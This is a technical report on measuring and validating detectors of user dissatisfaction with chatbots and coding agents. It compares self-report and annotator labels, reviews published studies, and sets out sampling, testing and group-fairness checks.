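| Interrupting | The agent was going wrong. | The user has had enough help. | What the user did or asked for next |
| Undoing edits | The edits were bad. | The user's plans changed. | Whether the user replaced them with code for the same purpose |
| Asking for a human | The chatbot failed. | Only staff can authorise the request. | What the chatbot had tried, and whether it had the authority |
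| Long conversation | Attempts kept failing. | The job is large or enjoyable. | How many separate parts of the job were finished |
| Leaving | The user gave up. | The user had the answer. | Whether the user soon returned with the same problem, or a one-question survey of a random sample |

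## Getting labels to check the signals against

Measuring how often these signals are right requires knowing which users were actually dissatisfied. A self-report label comes from the user, for example through a thumbs-down or a survey answer, while an annotator label comes from someone who reads or hears the conversation. In the spreadsheet conversation that ended with "fine", the user knows whether "fine" meant resignation, but an annotator can only guess, perhaps by imagining their own reaction to a three-line formula.

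### What goes wrong with each kind of label

Dissatisfaction, as defined earlier, is the user's own judgement, so the user's answer is usually the better label. But the few users who answer may not be typical. Suppose 5 percent of users are dissatisfied. If 6 percent of them answer a survey and 2 percent of everyone else does, about 14 percent of the answers will come from dissatisfied users. If only 1 percent of the dissatisfied users answer, because most have already closed the window, that share falls below 3 percent.

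This also distorts tests of a detector. People who type out their complaints may be more willing to fill in a survey than people who leave quietly. If so, a detector tested only on those who answer would appear to have higher recall than it does.

The timing of the question also causes problems. A user asked a week later may remember the finished spreadsheet but not the two failed attempts. Asking mid-conversation avoids this, but it annoys people and can change the text that the detector is supposed to read, because someone who has just pressed "not satisfied" has less reason to type "that's wrong" as well. Some people also give higher ratings than they think are deserved, out of politeness.

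Annotators can label any conversation, including those of users who ignore surveys. However, they don't know what the user wanted the answer for, how the user normally writes, or what happened afterwards. They may judge by their own preferences, so an annotator who likes detail might see nothing wrong with a long answer that exasperated the user. They also rely on many of the same cues as detectors, such as full stops or, for the Alexa annotators, rephrased requests, so the two can agree and both be wrong.

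Instructions can also make annotators' ratings match users' ratings much more or less closely. Bodigutla and colleagues compared two schemes. In one, annotators saw the full conversation and rated each response separately by how well it met the user's goal. As mentioned earlier, these ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with users' own. In an older scheme, annotators kept a running rating of the dialogue, and the correlation with users' running ratings was only 0.36.

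### Felt and perceived emotion

Affective computing, the field that builds software to recognise emotions, has the same problem with labels. Much of its work has assumed that a face reveals what a person feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for this assumption for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It cites an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face, such as a scowl for anger, in 22 percent of emotional episodes, with a range of 11 to 35 percent across the six emotions.

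People made the expected face 22 percent of the times they felt the emotion, which is its recall. Nobody could calculate an overall specificity, because most studies didn't report how often people made the same face without feeling the emotion. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Similarly, counting swear words only in dissatisfied conversations wouldn't show how often users swear when they aren't dissatisfied. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* describes a study in which famous actors also portrayed the same emotion with a variety of faces.

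These percentages don't carry over to chat logs, since people don't choose their facial movements the way they choose words. The review is more relevant for its discussion of what researchers compared the faces with. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that reliably identifies an emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore have to rely on somebody's judgement, which may be the participant's, an observer's, or their own assumption that, for example, a spider is frightening. Barrett and colleagues point out that people often call agreement between such judgements "accuracy", although everyone could be wrong.

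Self-report has limits too, because people can have an emotion without being aware of it or able to put it into words. This is a serious problem when asking users whether they felt frustrated, but less so when asking whether an answer gave them what they needed, which most people can say.

*Assessing agreement of observer- and self-annotations in spontaneous multimodal emotion data* (2008) compared felt and perceived emotion directly. People played a multiplayer video game and then rated their own arousal (how excited they were) and valence (how pleasant the feeling was). Observers rated some of the recordings. Agreement between observers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, and agreement between observers and players was somewhat lower.

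Truong, van Leeuwen and de Jong (2012), in *Speech-based recognition of self-reported and observed emotion in a dimensional space*, trained software on similar recordings to predict the players' own ratings and observers' ratings from the players' voices and words. It was much worse at predicting the players' own ratings, and averaging several observers' ratings improved the predictions. The gap is to be expected, because observers and software both depend on what is in the recording, while the players also knew things it didn't capture. So a detector will tend to look better when researchers test it against annotators' ratings, as they did with the calls to eye patients, than against users' own.

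### When annotators disagree

The closest comparison to a chatbot comes from Tsinghua University. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, had 51 people put their own questions to 25 others, who looked up the answers and replied as if they were an AI system. The study collected 1,131 dialogues in Chinese over 45 days. Users rated each reply, and then the whole dialogue, soon after it ended. Annotators working in groups of three later gave their own ratings, after instructions to put themselves in the user's place. If the ratings are reduced to satisfied or not satisfied, the results are:

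| Annotators' votes | User agreed with the majority about the dialogue | User agreed with the majority about a single turn |
|---|---|---|
| Three to none | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Two to one | 63.8% | 65.9% |

When the annotators split, the user sided with the lone annotator more than a third of the time. A company that stores only the majority label can't distinguish these labels, which are right about 64 percent of the time, from unanimous ones, which are right about 91 percent of the time. Even the 91 percent may be too high for dissatisfied users, because it combines them with satisfied users, whom annotators could be better at judging.

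Chu and colleagues examined 33 dialogues in which the user's rating and the annotators' differed by at least two points on the five-point scale. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied than the annotators. Eight of these users thought the replies were too short to be useful, three thought they were too long, and two complained that they came too slowly. Another eight gave no reason. One user made the same criticisms as the annotators but still gave a high rating, possibly out of politeness, since the users knew that a person was writing the replies.

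Annotators who disagree are often asked to talk until they agree. When Chu and colleagues tried this, kappa for whole dialogues rose from 0.17 to 0.99. They tested whether it also brought the annotators closer to the users by taking pairs of dialogues that the same user had rated differently and checking whether the annotators preferred the one the user had rated higher. The annotators did so for 75.3 percent of pairs before the revisions and 73.1 percent after the discussion, with the top two grades merged, so their near-perfect agreement was no evidence that they understood the users better.

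Another remedy is to remove annotators who disagree with the rest. *Knowing Your Annotator* describes emotion researchers who discarded labels that fell outside the majority or agreed poorly with the others. That makes sense for an annotator who clicks at random, but one who often disagrees because they notice that a reply is condescending may be the most useful person in the group. A better way to identify carelessness is to give annotators some conversations twice and check whether each person's labels stay the same.

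### Labels from ChatGPT users

Self-report labels for individual chatbot responses are rare. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, collected some by paying people to look through their past 30 days of ChatGPT history. Each participant received £6 for submitting at least two conversations containing a response they disliked, plus £0.75 for each further response and £1.50 for each further conversation, up to five conversations in all. Participants rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10, explained it, and identified any later message in which they tried to fix the problem.

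The researchers received 511 responses from 107 people and kept 377 from 94 people. They removed conversations that participants barely remembered, those held for fun or testing, and any with a model other than GPT-3.5. They also removed cases where they found the dissatisfaction unconvincing. That probably removed some careless answers, but it means the remaining labels are self-reports that two researchers also found believable. It is awkward to delete cases because an outsider doesn't understand them if users are the authority on their own dissatisfaction.

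In about a third of cases, users did nothing further about the problem, and some left. When they did react, they most often made the request more specific. Only 2 of 500 coded reactions were repeats of the request with added emphasis, such as capitals or quotation marks. A detector that looks for repeated requests in capitals would have found almost none of these users, although the count excludes capitals in other kinds of message.

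Participants went looking for bad responses, so the dataset can't show how common bad responses are. The payments could also have led participants to mark trivial faults for another £0.75, or to stop after the two required conversations and leave other bad responses unmarked. An unmarked response is therefore weak evidence that the user was satisfied with it.

### The Tohoku study

Saito and colleagues, at Tohoku University and other Japanese institutions, used the English part of this dataset to test whether software can detect dissatisfaction from what users write next. They labeled a user's message dissatisfied if it came immediately after a response the user had marked. They dropped 50 of the original 157 dialogues because the user wrote nothing after the marked response. The remaining 107 dialogues contained 824 messages, 147 of them (17.8 percent) labeled dissatisfied. A detector that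 reads the next message would miss the dissatisfaction in all 50 dropped dialogues, nearly a third of the original set.

The study measures detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector gives every message a score, and the researchers calculate precision and recall at each possible threshold for flagging. The area under the resulting curve is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls. For example, if a detector ranks ten messages and the two dissatisfied ones come first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, so the area is about 75 percent. A perfect ranking scores 100 percent, and a random one scores about the prevalence of dissatisfaction, here 17.8 percent.

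The table shows three of the twelve methods. The researchers trained BERT-small, a small language model, on some of the labels, but only prompted GPT-5.1. Local outlier factor, a form of anomaly detection, turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and gives a high score to text far from its neighbours.

| What the detector saw | BERT-small | GPT-5.1 | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
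| The user's message | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| ChatGPT's response | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| ChatGPT's response and the user's message | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous and current messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

BERT-small scored 33.1 percent from the user's message alone, which is well above chance and the best result for that input, but it scored 32.0 percent from ChatGPT's response alone, with nothing the user wrote afterwards. The difference is much smaller than the variation between the five random splits of the data, so the user's words may have added little to what a model could learn from the response. Messages from the same dialogue could also appear in both the training and test data, so BERT-small may have learned to recognise the topics or habits of people who marked many responses.

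GPT-5.1 was at a disadvantage because its prompt asked for a 0 or 1, so it couldn't rank doubtful messages below obvious ones. For a yes-or-no detector, a recall of 65 percent and a precision of 30 percent would give an area of about 26 percent, close to GPT-5.1's score. The prompt also told it to answer 1 if the user "might be feeling dissatisfied", which makes false positives more likely.

GPT-5.1 fell almost to chance when it was also given ChatGPT's response, which is more surprising, since a human reader would want that context. In one example, ChatGPT explains how to write a search function, and the user changes topic by replying with a line of code that displays search results. GPT-5.1 wrongly labeled this reply as dissatisfied only when it was given the response too. Asking the model for a score, and whether the response had met the request, might work better.

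Anomaly detection improved the most with the user's previous message as added input. All eight versions improved, by 0.7 to 12.8 percentage points. The dissatisfied messages that became easier to find averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for those that were already easy to find, and they differed more in style from the message before. For example, one user asked "How do i uninstall wgcebas from my pc", got general advice, and wrote "Isnt there other way to delete it". The case for comparing users' messages with their own earlier ones is still tentative, because each test set contained only about 44 dissatisfied messages and including the previous message made almost no difference to BERT-small.

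The labels also limit what any detector could achieve, because users marked responses and not their own messages. Someone can dislike a response and then write a neutral request for something else. That request is labeled dissatisfied, although it may show no sign of dissatisfaction. The dataset also has messages with very similar content and opposite labels. A score of 33 percent is therefore due partly to weak detectors and partly to messages with nothing to detect. Having people label the same messages without seeing the users' marks would help separate these two causes.

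### A sampling procedure

A company can avoid several of these problems with its own product, because it can choose conversations at random and ask users soon afterwards. Using the definition written earlier for the engineer looking for bugs, the procedure could be:

1. Count the flagged and unflagged conversations from a given period, and draw a random sample from each group. Take at most one conversation per user, so that a few heavy users don't dominate.
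2. Ask a separate random sample of users one short question when a conversation seems to have ended, such as "Did the chatbot's answers give you what you needed?" Choose them without regard to flags, and record who didn't answer.
3. Have at least two annotators label each sampled conversation independently. Show them the whole conversation, but not the flag or the user's answer, and let them choose "cannot tell".
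4. Give the annotators some conversations whose users did answer, including plenty who answered "no", to find out how often annotators recognise a dissatisfied user.
5. Store every label separately, along with the annotator's reason. If two annotators disagree, get a third label, but keep the first two.

The record of who didn't answer is useful because the company knows whether those users' conversations were flagged. If users with flagged conversations answer half as often as others, the company can give each of their answers twice the weight. This corrects only for differences that the log shows, and the log doesn't show whether polite, unhappy users ignored the question more often than polite, happy ones.

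The fourth step needs many invitations. If 5 percent of users answer and 5 percent of those say "no", finding 150 dissatisfied users takes 60,000 invitations. A large chatbot company could send that many in a day, while a small one may do better to interview a few dozen users.

### How many labels

Only dissatisfied conversations count towards recall, so the accuracy of an estimate depends on how many of them the sample contains. Suppose recall is about 60 percent and the company wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. It needs about 92 dissatisfied conversations (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1²). If 5 percent of conversations are dissatisfied, a simple random sample must contain about 92 ÷ 0.05, or 1,840 conversations. Estimating recall to within 5 points would take four times as many, about 7,400.

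Sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately reduces the work a little. Suppose there are 100,000 conversations and the detector has a recall of 60 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. A typical result would be:

| | All conversations | Labeled | Labeled dissatisfied | Estimated dissatisfied in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12,500 | 300 | 72 (24%) | 3,000 |
| Unflagged | 87,500 | 1,200 | 27 (2.25%) | 1,969 |

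The estimated recall is 3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 1,969), or 60 percent. This estimate is again accurate to within about 10 points, but it uses 1,500 labeled conversations instead of 1,840. Dividing the raw counts, 72 ÷ (72 + 27), would wrongly give 73 percent, because the sample contains a much larger share of the flagged conversations than of the unflagged ones.

Most of the uncertainty about recall comes from the unflagged conversations, so the company shouldn't label mostly flagged ones, even though those contain more complaints. If it labeled only 100 unflagged conversations, it would expect to find about two dissatisfied users. If it happened to find one, it would estimate recall at 77 percent, and if it found four, at 46 percent.

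Small labeling errors matter for the same reason. Suppose annotators recognise every dissatisfied user but also wrongly label 2 percent of the other conversations as dissatisfied. Among the 87,500 unflagged conversations, that adds about 1,700 false misses to the 2,000 real ones, and the estimated recall drops from 60 to 46 percent. Annotators should take particular care with unflagged conversations that someone has labeled dissatisfied. A sample of this size would contain only a few dozen of them, so the company could also ask those users what they thought.

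## Comparing detectors and testing what their scores show

Once a company has labels, it can compare detectors. Language models usually outperform other detectors when annotators supply the labels, but they do much worse when users supply them.

### Four kinds of detector

Keyword lists, like the Claude Code pattern, are cheap to run, and anyone can see why they flagged something.

A sentiment model is usually a small language model trained on texts labeled positive or negative. It estimates the probability that a new text is negative, so it can recognise unhappy wording that isn't on any list. Emotion models work the same way, with labels such as anger and joy. Neither kind of model measures satisfaction directly. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) reports that in a survey inside SAP's business software, 22 percent of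 people who left a negative comment still said they were satisfied with the application. Positive comments nearly always came from satisfied people.

A feature-based model turns the conversation into a list of numbers and learns from labeled conversations how much weight to give each number. One number is the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two messages share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "I need Friday evening" and "I said Friday evening" share three of five distinct words, so their index is 0.6. A high value suggests the user is repeating a request. Logistic regression converts the weighted sum of the numbers, z, into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

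A prompted language model reads the transcript along with a description of dissatisfaction, and perhaps a few labeled examples, and returns a label or score. It needs no training and can use context, but it costs more to run and its output depends on the wording of the prompt.

How much dissatisfaction a detector finds can depend more on its rules than on how users behave. *UXBench* (2026) analyzed 40,000 chat sessions. Patterns for complaining or dismissive wording found 386 cases, while rules for repeated or reworded requests found 15,110. Users pressed the dislike button 65 times. If a company added these counts together, the accuracy of the total would depend almost entirely on whether repeating a request means a user is dissatisfied.

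### The Telepathy Labs comparison

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested all four kinds of detector on 555 real dialogues from one week of their company's booking and reception system. Three in-house experts labeled each dialogue frustrated or not frustrated. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.48), and the team then settled the disagreements. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | What it read | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
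|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | User's words | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Sentiment model | User's last message | 51% | 58% | 72% |
| Sentiment model | Whole dialogue | 34% | 92% | 11% |
| Feature-based model | Whole dialogue | 78% | 46% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole dialogue | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | Whole dialogue | 92% | 66% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | Whole dialogue | 75% | 96% | 84% |

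The keyword list's perfect precision means very little. The list left almost every dialogue unflagged, and 67 percent of the unflagged dialogues were not frustrated, so about a third of all dialogues, or roughly 183, must have been frustrated. A recall of 1 percent then means one or two correct flags, and the reported F1 of 0.01 points to one, since two would have rounded to 0.02. The 95 percent confidence interval for precision runs from 2.5 to 100 percent for one correct flag out of one and from 16 to 100 percent for two out of two, so a list that was usually wrong could easily have produced either result.

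Users wrote little that the list could match. They averaged 3.1 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn and 7.8 per dialogue, and they often showed frustration by repeating themselves.

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o flagged about 238 dialogues as frustrated, of which 176 were, and missed only 7 frustrated ones. With two examples, it flagged about 131, of which 121 were frustrated, and missed 62. The two versions have similar overall scores but would suit different uses.

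Sentiment models that read whole dialogues reacted to the system's own apologies, such as "I'm sorry". The sentiment model in the table falsely flagged 89 percent of the calm dialogues when it read the whole dialogue, compared with 28 percent when it read only the user's last message. GPT-4o's macro F1, however, rose from 0.67 with the last message to 0.86 with the whole dialogue.

Every method had trouble with long negotiations over appointments, where a user may calmly refuse one time slot after another. GPT-4o's prompt probably contributed to its difficulty. The prompt included a warning to expect some back and forth over bookings, but it also listed repetition and rejecting the system's suggestions as signs of frustration. The language models also did poorly on dialogues of up to three turns, which contain little context. This is worrying because users who give up immediately produce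 very short dialogues.

### The same methods against users' ratings

Nobody asked the Telepathy Labs users whether they were frustrated, so the results show how well each detector matched the experts' judgments. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from the users themselves. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, prompted users to give one to five stars each time it finished a piece of work. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5 percent of the total.

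Three large language models predicted each session's rating from its full record. Their predictions' correlations with the real ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.23. Simpler models that used 15 features, including the sentiment of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to a shared repository, reached 0.24 to 0.29. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in ratings. The language models also tended to predict lower ratings than users gave, which averaged 4.07.

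Other comparisons with users' own labels also gave weak results. In the study by Saito and colleagues, GPT-5.1's average precision was about 26 percent, not far above the 17.8 percent expected from guessing. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), annotators agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.59) but much less with the users (0.22), and none of 39 features correlated strongly with users' ratings. These studies cover different tasks and measure success differently from the Telepathy Labs study, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Their results are still consistent with the finding by Truong, van Leeuwen and de Jong that software predicts observers' ratings better than people's own.

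### Google's study of 372 developers

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) is a good model for other studies because it checked one detector in several ways. The researchers studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. They randomly sampled 372 people from those who had made more than ten requests between March and May 2025. These people had written about 36,000 messages, and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The researchers treated each rating as the user's judgment of the assistant's previous answer, so they excluded the first message of each conversation.

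Developers often paste in error messages, and the model tended to misclassify these as negative. A developer who pastes "fatal error: file not found" may be calm. When the model rated a message negative, the researchers therefore used a second prompt to separate the error text from the developer's own words, then rated only those words.

This is a sensible correction, but it can also remove evidence of dissatisfaction. If the assistant's last suggestion caused the error, a user who pastes it back may be complaining. Under the study's instructions, human annotators count a new error caused directly by the assistant's suggestion as a sign of dissatisfaction.

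**Coverage.** The detector labeled about 7 percent of messages negative and 1 percent positive, while 0.6 percent of turns had a thumbs rating. It therefore supplies about 13 times as many examples to examine as thumbs ratings do. This doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a detector that flagged 8 percent of messages at random would have the same coverage.

**Agreement with ratings.** Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating from the user and positive or negative sentiment found by the detector. The two were associated (chi-square 7.98, p < 0.01), with a correlation of about 0.5. If both had split evenly between positive and negative, 24 agreements and 8 disagreements would give about the same result. But users had rated about 200 turns, so for roughly five in six of them the detector found no sentiment or had no later message to analyze. The association provides no information about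 the users in those turns.

**Agreement with annotators.** Two of the researchers labeled 50 messages per class, with an initial kappa of 0.72. The detector matched their final labels 75 percent of the time overall, with rates of 69 percent for positive, 75 percent for neutral and 85 percent for negative. The paper doesn't make clear whether these three rates are shares of the detector's labels or of the annotators' labels, and only the latter would show how often the detector missed dissatisfaction.

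Suppose they are shares of the detector's labels, so the 85 percent is precision. Out of every 1,000 messages, the detector called 70 negative, and about 60 of those were right. It called another 750 neutral, and a quarter of them, about 188, didn't match the annotators' label. Recall would be only about 24 percent if all 188 were really negative, but it could be close to 100 percent if nearly all were positive.

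If the percentages are instead shares of the annotators' labels, the 85 percent is recall, but only within the sample, where negative messages were heavily overrepresented. Each sampled message that the detector called neutral represents about 11 times as many messages in the logs as each one it called negative (750 ÷ 50 compared with 70 ÷ 50). If the detector called all the missed messages neutral, recall in the full logs would be about 35 percent, and precision would be unknown.

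The second reading seems more likely. With 50 messages in each of the detector's classes, every match rate would be an even percentage, but 69, 75 and 85 are all odd. The rates could also be odd because the researchers dropped some messages. On either reading, a company can't treat 85 percent as the share of dissatisfied messages that the detector would find.

A match on "neutral" also does not mean that the user was content. The annotators' instructions call this third label "Cannot Judge", so a match may mean only that neither the annotators nor the detector found enough evidence.

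**Later behavior.** The researchers averaged each user's sentiment over four weeks and checked whether that user returned in the next four. The correlation was 0.15 (p < 0.01), so sentiment accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in who returned. This is too weak to predict whether a particular developer will return, but it is still useful evidence because the score didn't include returning and the correlation was in the expected direction. Some of the correlation could be due to developers getting harder work or changing projects.

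### Rubrics written by a language model

Google's detector used a general prompt about sentiment. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, describe a Microsoft method called SPUR that learns what to look for from labeled conversations. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users marked with a like or dislike and gives up to three reasons for each, based on what the user wrote.
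2. It summarises the reasons in batches, carrying the summary from each batch into the next, until it has ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. For a new conversation, it decides which signs are present and scores each from 1 to 10 for its likely effect on the user's overall opinion. The final score is the satisfaction total minus the dissatisfaction total.

For Bing Copilot, the signs of dissatisfaction included repeating a request, pointing out an error and receiving an overly complex answer. If a user thanked the chatbot (+7), asked a follow-up question (+4) and pointed out an error (−6), the score would be 5. An engineer can see which signs produced that score, which is an advantage over a label alone.

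SPUR was slightly more accurate than GPT-4 judging satisfaction without a learned rubric, classifying 78.4 percent of the Bing Copilot conversations correctly compared with 76.6 percent. An older model scored 69.5 percent, and its other results match those of a model that gives every conversation the same label. SPUR learns only from dissatisfaction that users express in the conversation. If a user pressed dislike after an entirely neutral conversation, the first prompt instructs GPT-4 to return no reasons.

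Rubrics don't transfer well between products either. On three collections of task-oriented dialogues, a rubric learned from each collection improved F1 by 9 to 21 percent over the Bing Copilot rubric. For a booking system, eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction were new, including failed bookings and having to compromise on preferences.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, introduced PRAISE, a successor to SPUR. A language model proposes signs such as "User declines with 'No'" and writes example messages for each. Software then measures how closely real messages resemble the examples, and logistic regression turns the similarities into a prediction. PRAISE keeps only the signs that improve its predictions, and it doesn't need a large language model to process new conversations. Its F1 scores on the same three collections were 57 to 64, compared with 32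 to 42 for SPUR. The comparison put SPUR at a disadvantage, because it was designed for whole conversations but had to label single messages. The reference labels also came from annotators.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a SPUR-style detector on 6,474 responses that 90 users had rated. Its scores had a correlation of 0.13 with the users' ratings. A detector that also had a summary of how the same user had rated other conversations reached 0.36, and its F1 for dissatisfied responses was 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the SPUR-style detector. All the language-model detectors in this comparison used a small model, Qwen3-8B, but a stronger model reached a correlation of only 0.42 in a test with 20 users. Part of the benefit of the summary comes from knowing which users rate generously. A much simpler method, which reused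 the user's ratings of similar responses, had a correlation of 0.33.

Breaking the question into parts may also help. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a model asked directly how satisfied a user would be did worse than always guessing the average. When it answered more specific questions first, and the researchers adjusted its answers to match each human judge, the typical error was about half that of guessing the average.

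The most recent successor, *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), applies this idea to behavior. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a model called STaRS on people's own ratings of the AI summaries above search results. The model interprets each action before predicting a rating. For example, someone who opens a search result and reads for more than 30 seconds may have found the summary inadequate, or the summary may have made them curious. STaRS uses the question, the summary and the opened page to choose between these explanations. It predicted ratings better than the methods the researchers compared it with, but it was trained for search, so a chat product would need its own ratings.

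### Checking one language model against another

Large models are expensive to run, so companies often train a cheaper model to imitate one. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 label 100,000 conversations for signs such as gratitude, trained a small classifier on 80,000 of them and tested it on the rest. That test measures how well the classifier reproduces GPT-4's labels, including the wrong ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied, and 60 of them complain openly. A large model flags those 60, plus another 60 who are angry at someone else. A small model that copies it perfectly agrees with it 100 percent of the time, but has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 60 percent. Using a model from a different company doesn't solve the problem, since both models could mistake anger at an airline for anger at the chatbot.

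In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to label signs of trouble in coding sessions, then trained a smaller model to reproduce the labels. They say that comparing the smaller model's labels with o3's measures consistency, "not human-verified correctness".

Baumann and colleagues took a better approach with their coding sessions. They tested several models and several wordings of each prompt against experts' labels, then used the best combination on the full dataset. They still warned that language models are not reliable annotators. Anyone who chooses a detector this way should also keep some labels back for a final test, because the top score among many candidates is partly due to luck.

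### A test plan

Before testing, the company should fix the definition, the detector and the pass mark.

**Agreement with self-report.** The company calculates the detector's precision and recall, with confidence intervals, by comparing its output with the users' replies collected in the sampling procedure described earlier. It should also test two simple alternatives on the same conversations, such as counting messages and judging only the chatbot's answer. If the detector doesn't outperform them, reading the user's words hasn't improved detection. Annotators' labels can supplement the users' replies, but the company should report the results for each separately.

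**Separation from task difficulty.** Hard tasks lead to more corrections and longer conversations even when users are content. In the Google study, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 4 for neutral ones. To check for this, reviewers can rate the difficulty of each request before seeing the rest of the conversation. The company then compares flags among users who gave the same answer to the survey. A result might look like this:

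| Share of conversations flagged | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfied | 5% | 20% |
| User dissatisfied | 60% | 65% |

This detector responds to dissatisfaction, but it flags satisfied users four times as often when their task is hard. If 90 percent of users are satisfied and the share of hard tasks rises from 20 to 40 percent, the share of users flagged will rise from 13 to 16 percent even though users are as satisfied as before.

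**Separation from general rudeness.** The company can add a swear word to messages from satisfied users without changing their meaning and see whether the label changes. For example, "that works" could become "that fucking works". The company should also remove swear words from real complaints, since a good detector would still flag "you deleted my tests". Edited messages can sound artificial, so it should also compare the detector's labels for satisfied users who often swear with those for satisfied users who don't.

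**Prediction of later behavior.** A company can test whether a score predicts that users will return with the same problem, cancel a subscription or reverse an agent's work. The outcome must not be part of the score, and the company should compare users with similar past usage, since occasional users are more likely to leave anyway. The coding study that used o3 shows why each signal needs its own test. It measured success by whether projects accepted the agent's changes and how much of its code survived. Success was 13 percentage points less common after users asked to undo work, but frustration made no detectable difference. The frustration labels may have been poor, or frustrated developers may have ended up with code they could use.

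How accurate a detector must be depends on its use. An engineer looking for bugs mainly needs precision. If 10 percent of conversations are dissatisfied, reading 50 at random will turn up about 5, while reading 50 flagged by a detector with 40 percent precision will turn up about 20. That detector is useful even if it misses most dissatisfied conversations. Comparing two releases is more demanding, because the detector's recall and specificity have to be the same for both.

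For automatic decisions, the company can calculate the minimum precision it needs from costs. Suppose transferring a caller to a human costs €4, and transferring a dissatisfied caller saves €12 in lost business. Transfers then save more than they cost if precision is above 4 ÷ 12, or 33 percent. GPT-4o's precision at Telepathy Labs was 74 percent, well above this minimum. But if 5 percent of callers were frustrated, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of only about 23 percent, and the transfers would lose money.

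The lower end of the confidence interval should also meet the pass mark. If 40 of 50 flags are correct, precision is 80 percent, but the interval runs from about 66 to 90 percent. A lower end of 66 percent is enough for the transfers, but not for a use that needs 75 percent.

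## Testing whether the signal means the same across groups and over time

A detector can meet its performance threshold for all users combined and still work much better for some than for others. This matters when a company compares countries, age groups or months, because these comparisons assume measurement invariance, which means that the same score reflects the same level of dissatisfaction in each group and at each time.

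### A false gap between two groups

For a detector that either flags a conversation or doesn't, invariance has a simple definition. Let D be 1 if the user was dissatisfied and 0 if not, and let G be the user's group. The detector is invariant if, for both values of D,

P(flag | D, G) = P(flag | D)

A signal means the same across groups if, once we know whether a user was dissatisfied, knowing their group doesn't change the chance of a flag. Recall and specificity are then the same in every group. Machine learning fairness researchers call this condition equalized odds.

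Suppose users in groups A and B are equally dissatisfied, but those in group B swear three times as often, whether or not they are dissatisfied. A detector counts swearing and flags a user with probability 0.01 × 10ᴰ × 3ᴳ, where D is 1 for a dissatisfied user and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. Dissatisfaction multiplies the chance of a flag by 10, and belonging to group B multiplies it by 3. Invariance fails here because it would require the group multiplier to be 1.

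| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Satisfied conversations | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 270 |
| Share of all conversations flagged | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Recall | 10% | 30% |
| Specificity | 99% | 97% |
| Precision | 53% | 53% |

A dashboard would make group B look three times as unhappy as group A. For group A to reach the same 5.7 percent, its users would have to be dissatisfied in 52 percent of their conversations. An engineer who reads flagged conversations to look for bugs would also see three times as many real complaints from group B, so problems that mainly affect group A would take longer to find.

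Precision is the same in both groups, so checking a sample of flags from each would not reveal the problem. Precision can also differ between groups when invariance holds, because precision depends on prevalence. A test of invariance therefore has to compare recall and specificity, which requires labeling unflagged conversations in every group.

### Dialect

The best-known failures of this kind involve toxicity detectors, which are meant to identify abusive posts. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of labeled tweets. The classifiers tended to flag tweets in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

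In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on tweets that annotators had labeled were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in, which is evidence that the labels contributed to the higher rate. Differences in what the tweets were about could in principle also contribute.

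Biased labels can hide a biased detector of dissatisfaction. If annotators misread a signal, such as a full stop, a detector trained on their labels will repeat the mistake, so its recall and specificity against those labels can look equal in every group. Only users' own answers can show that both the annotators and the detector are wrong, so comparisons between groups need self-report labels more than most tests do.

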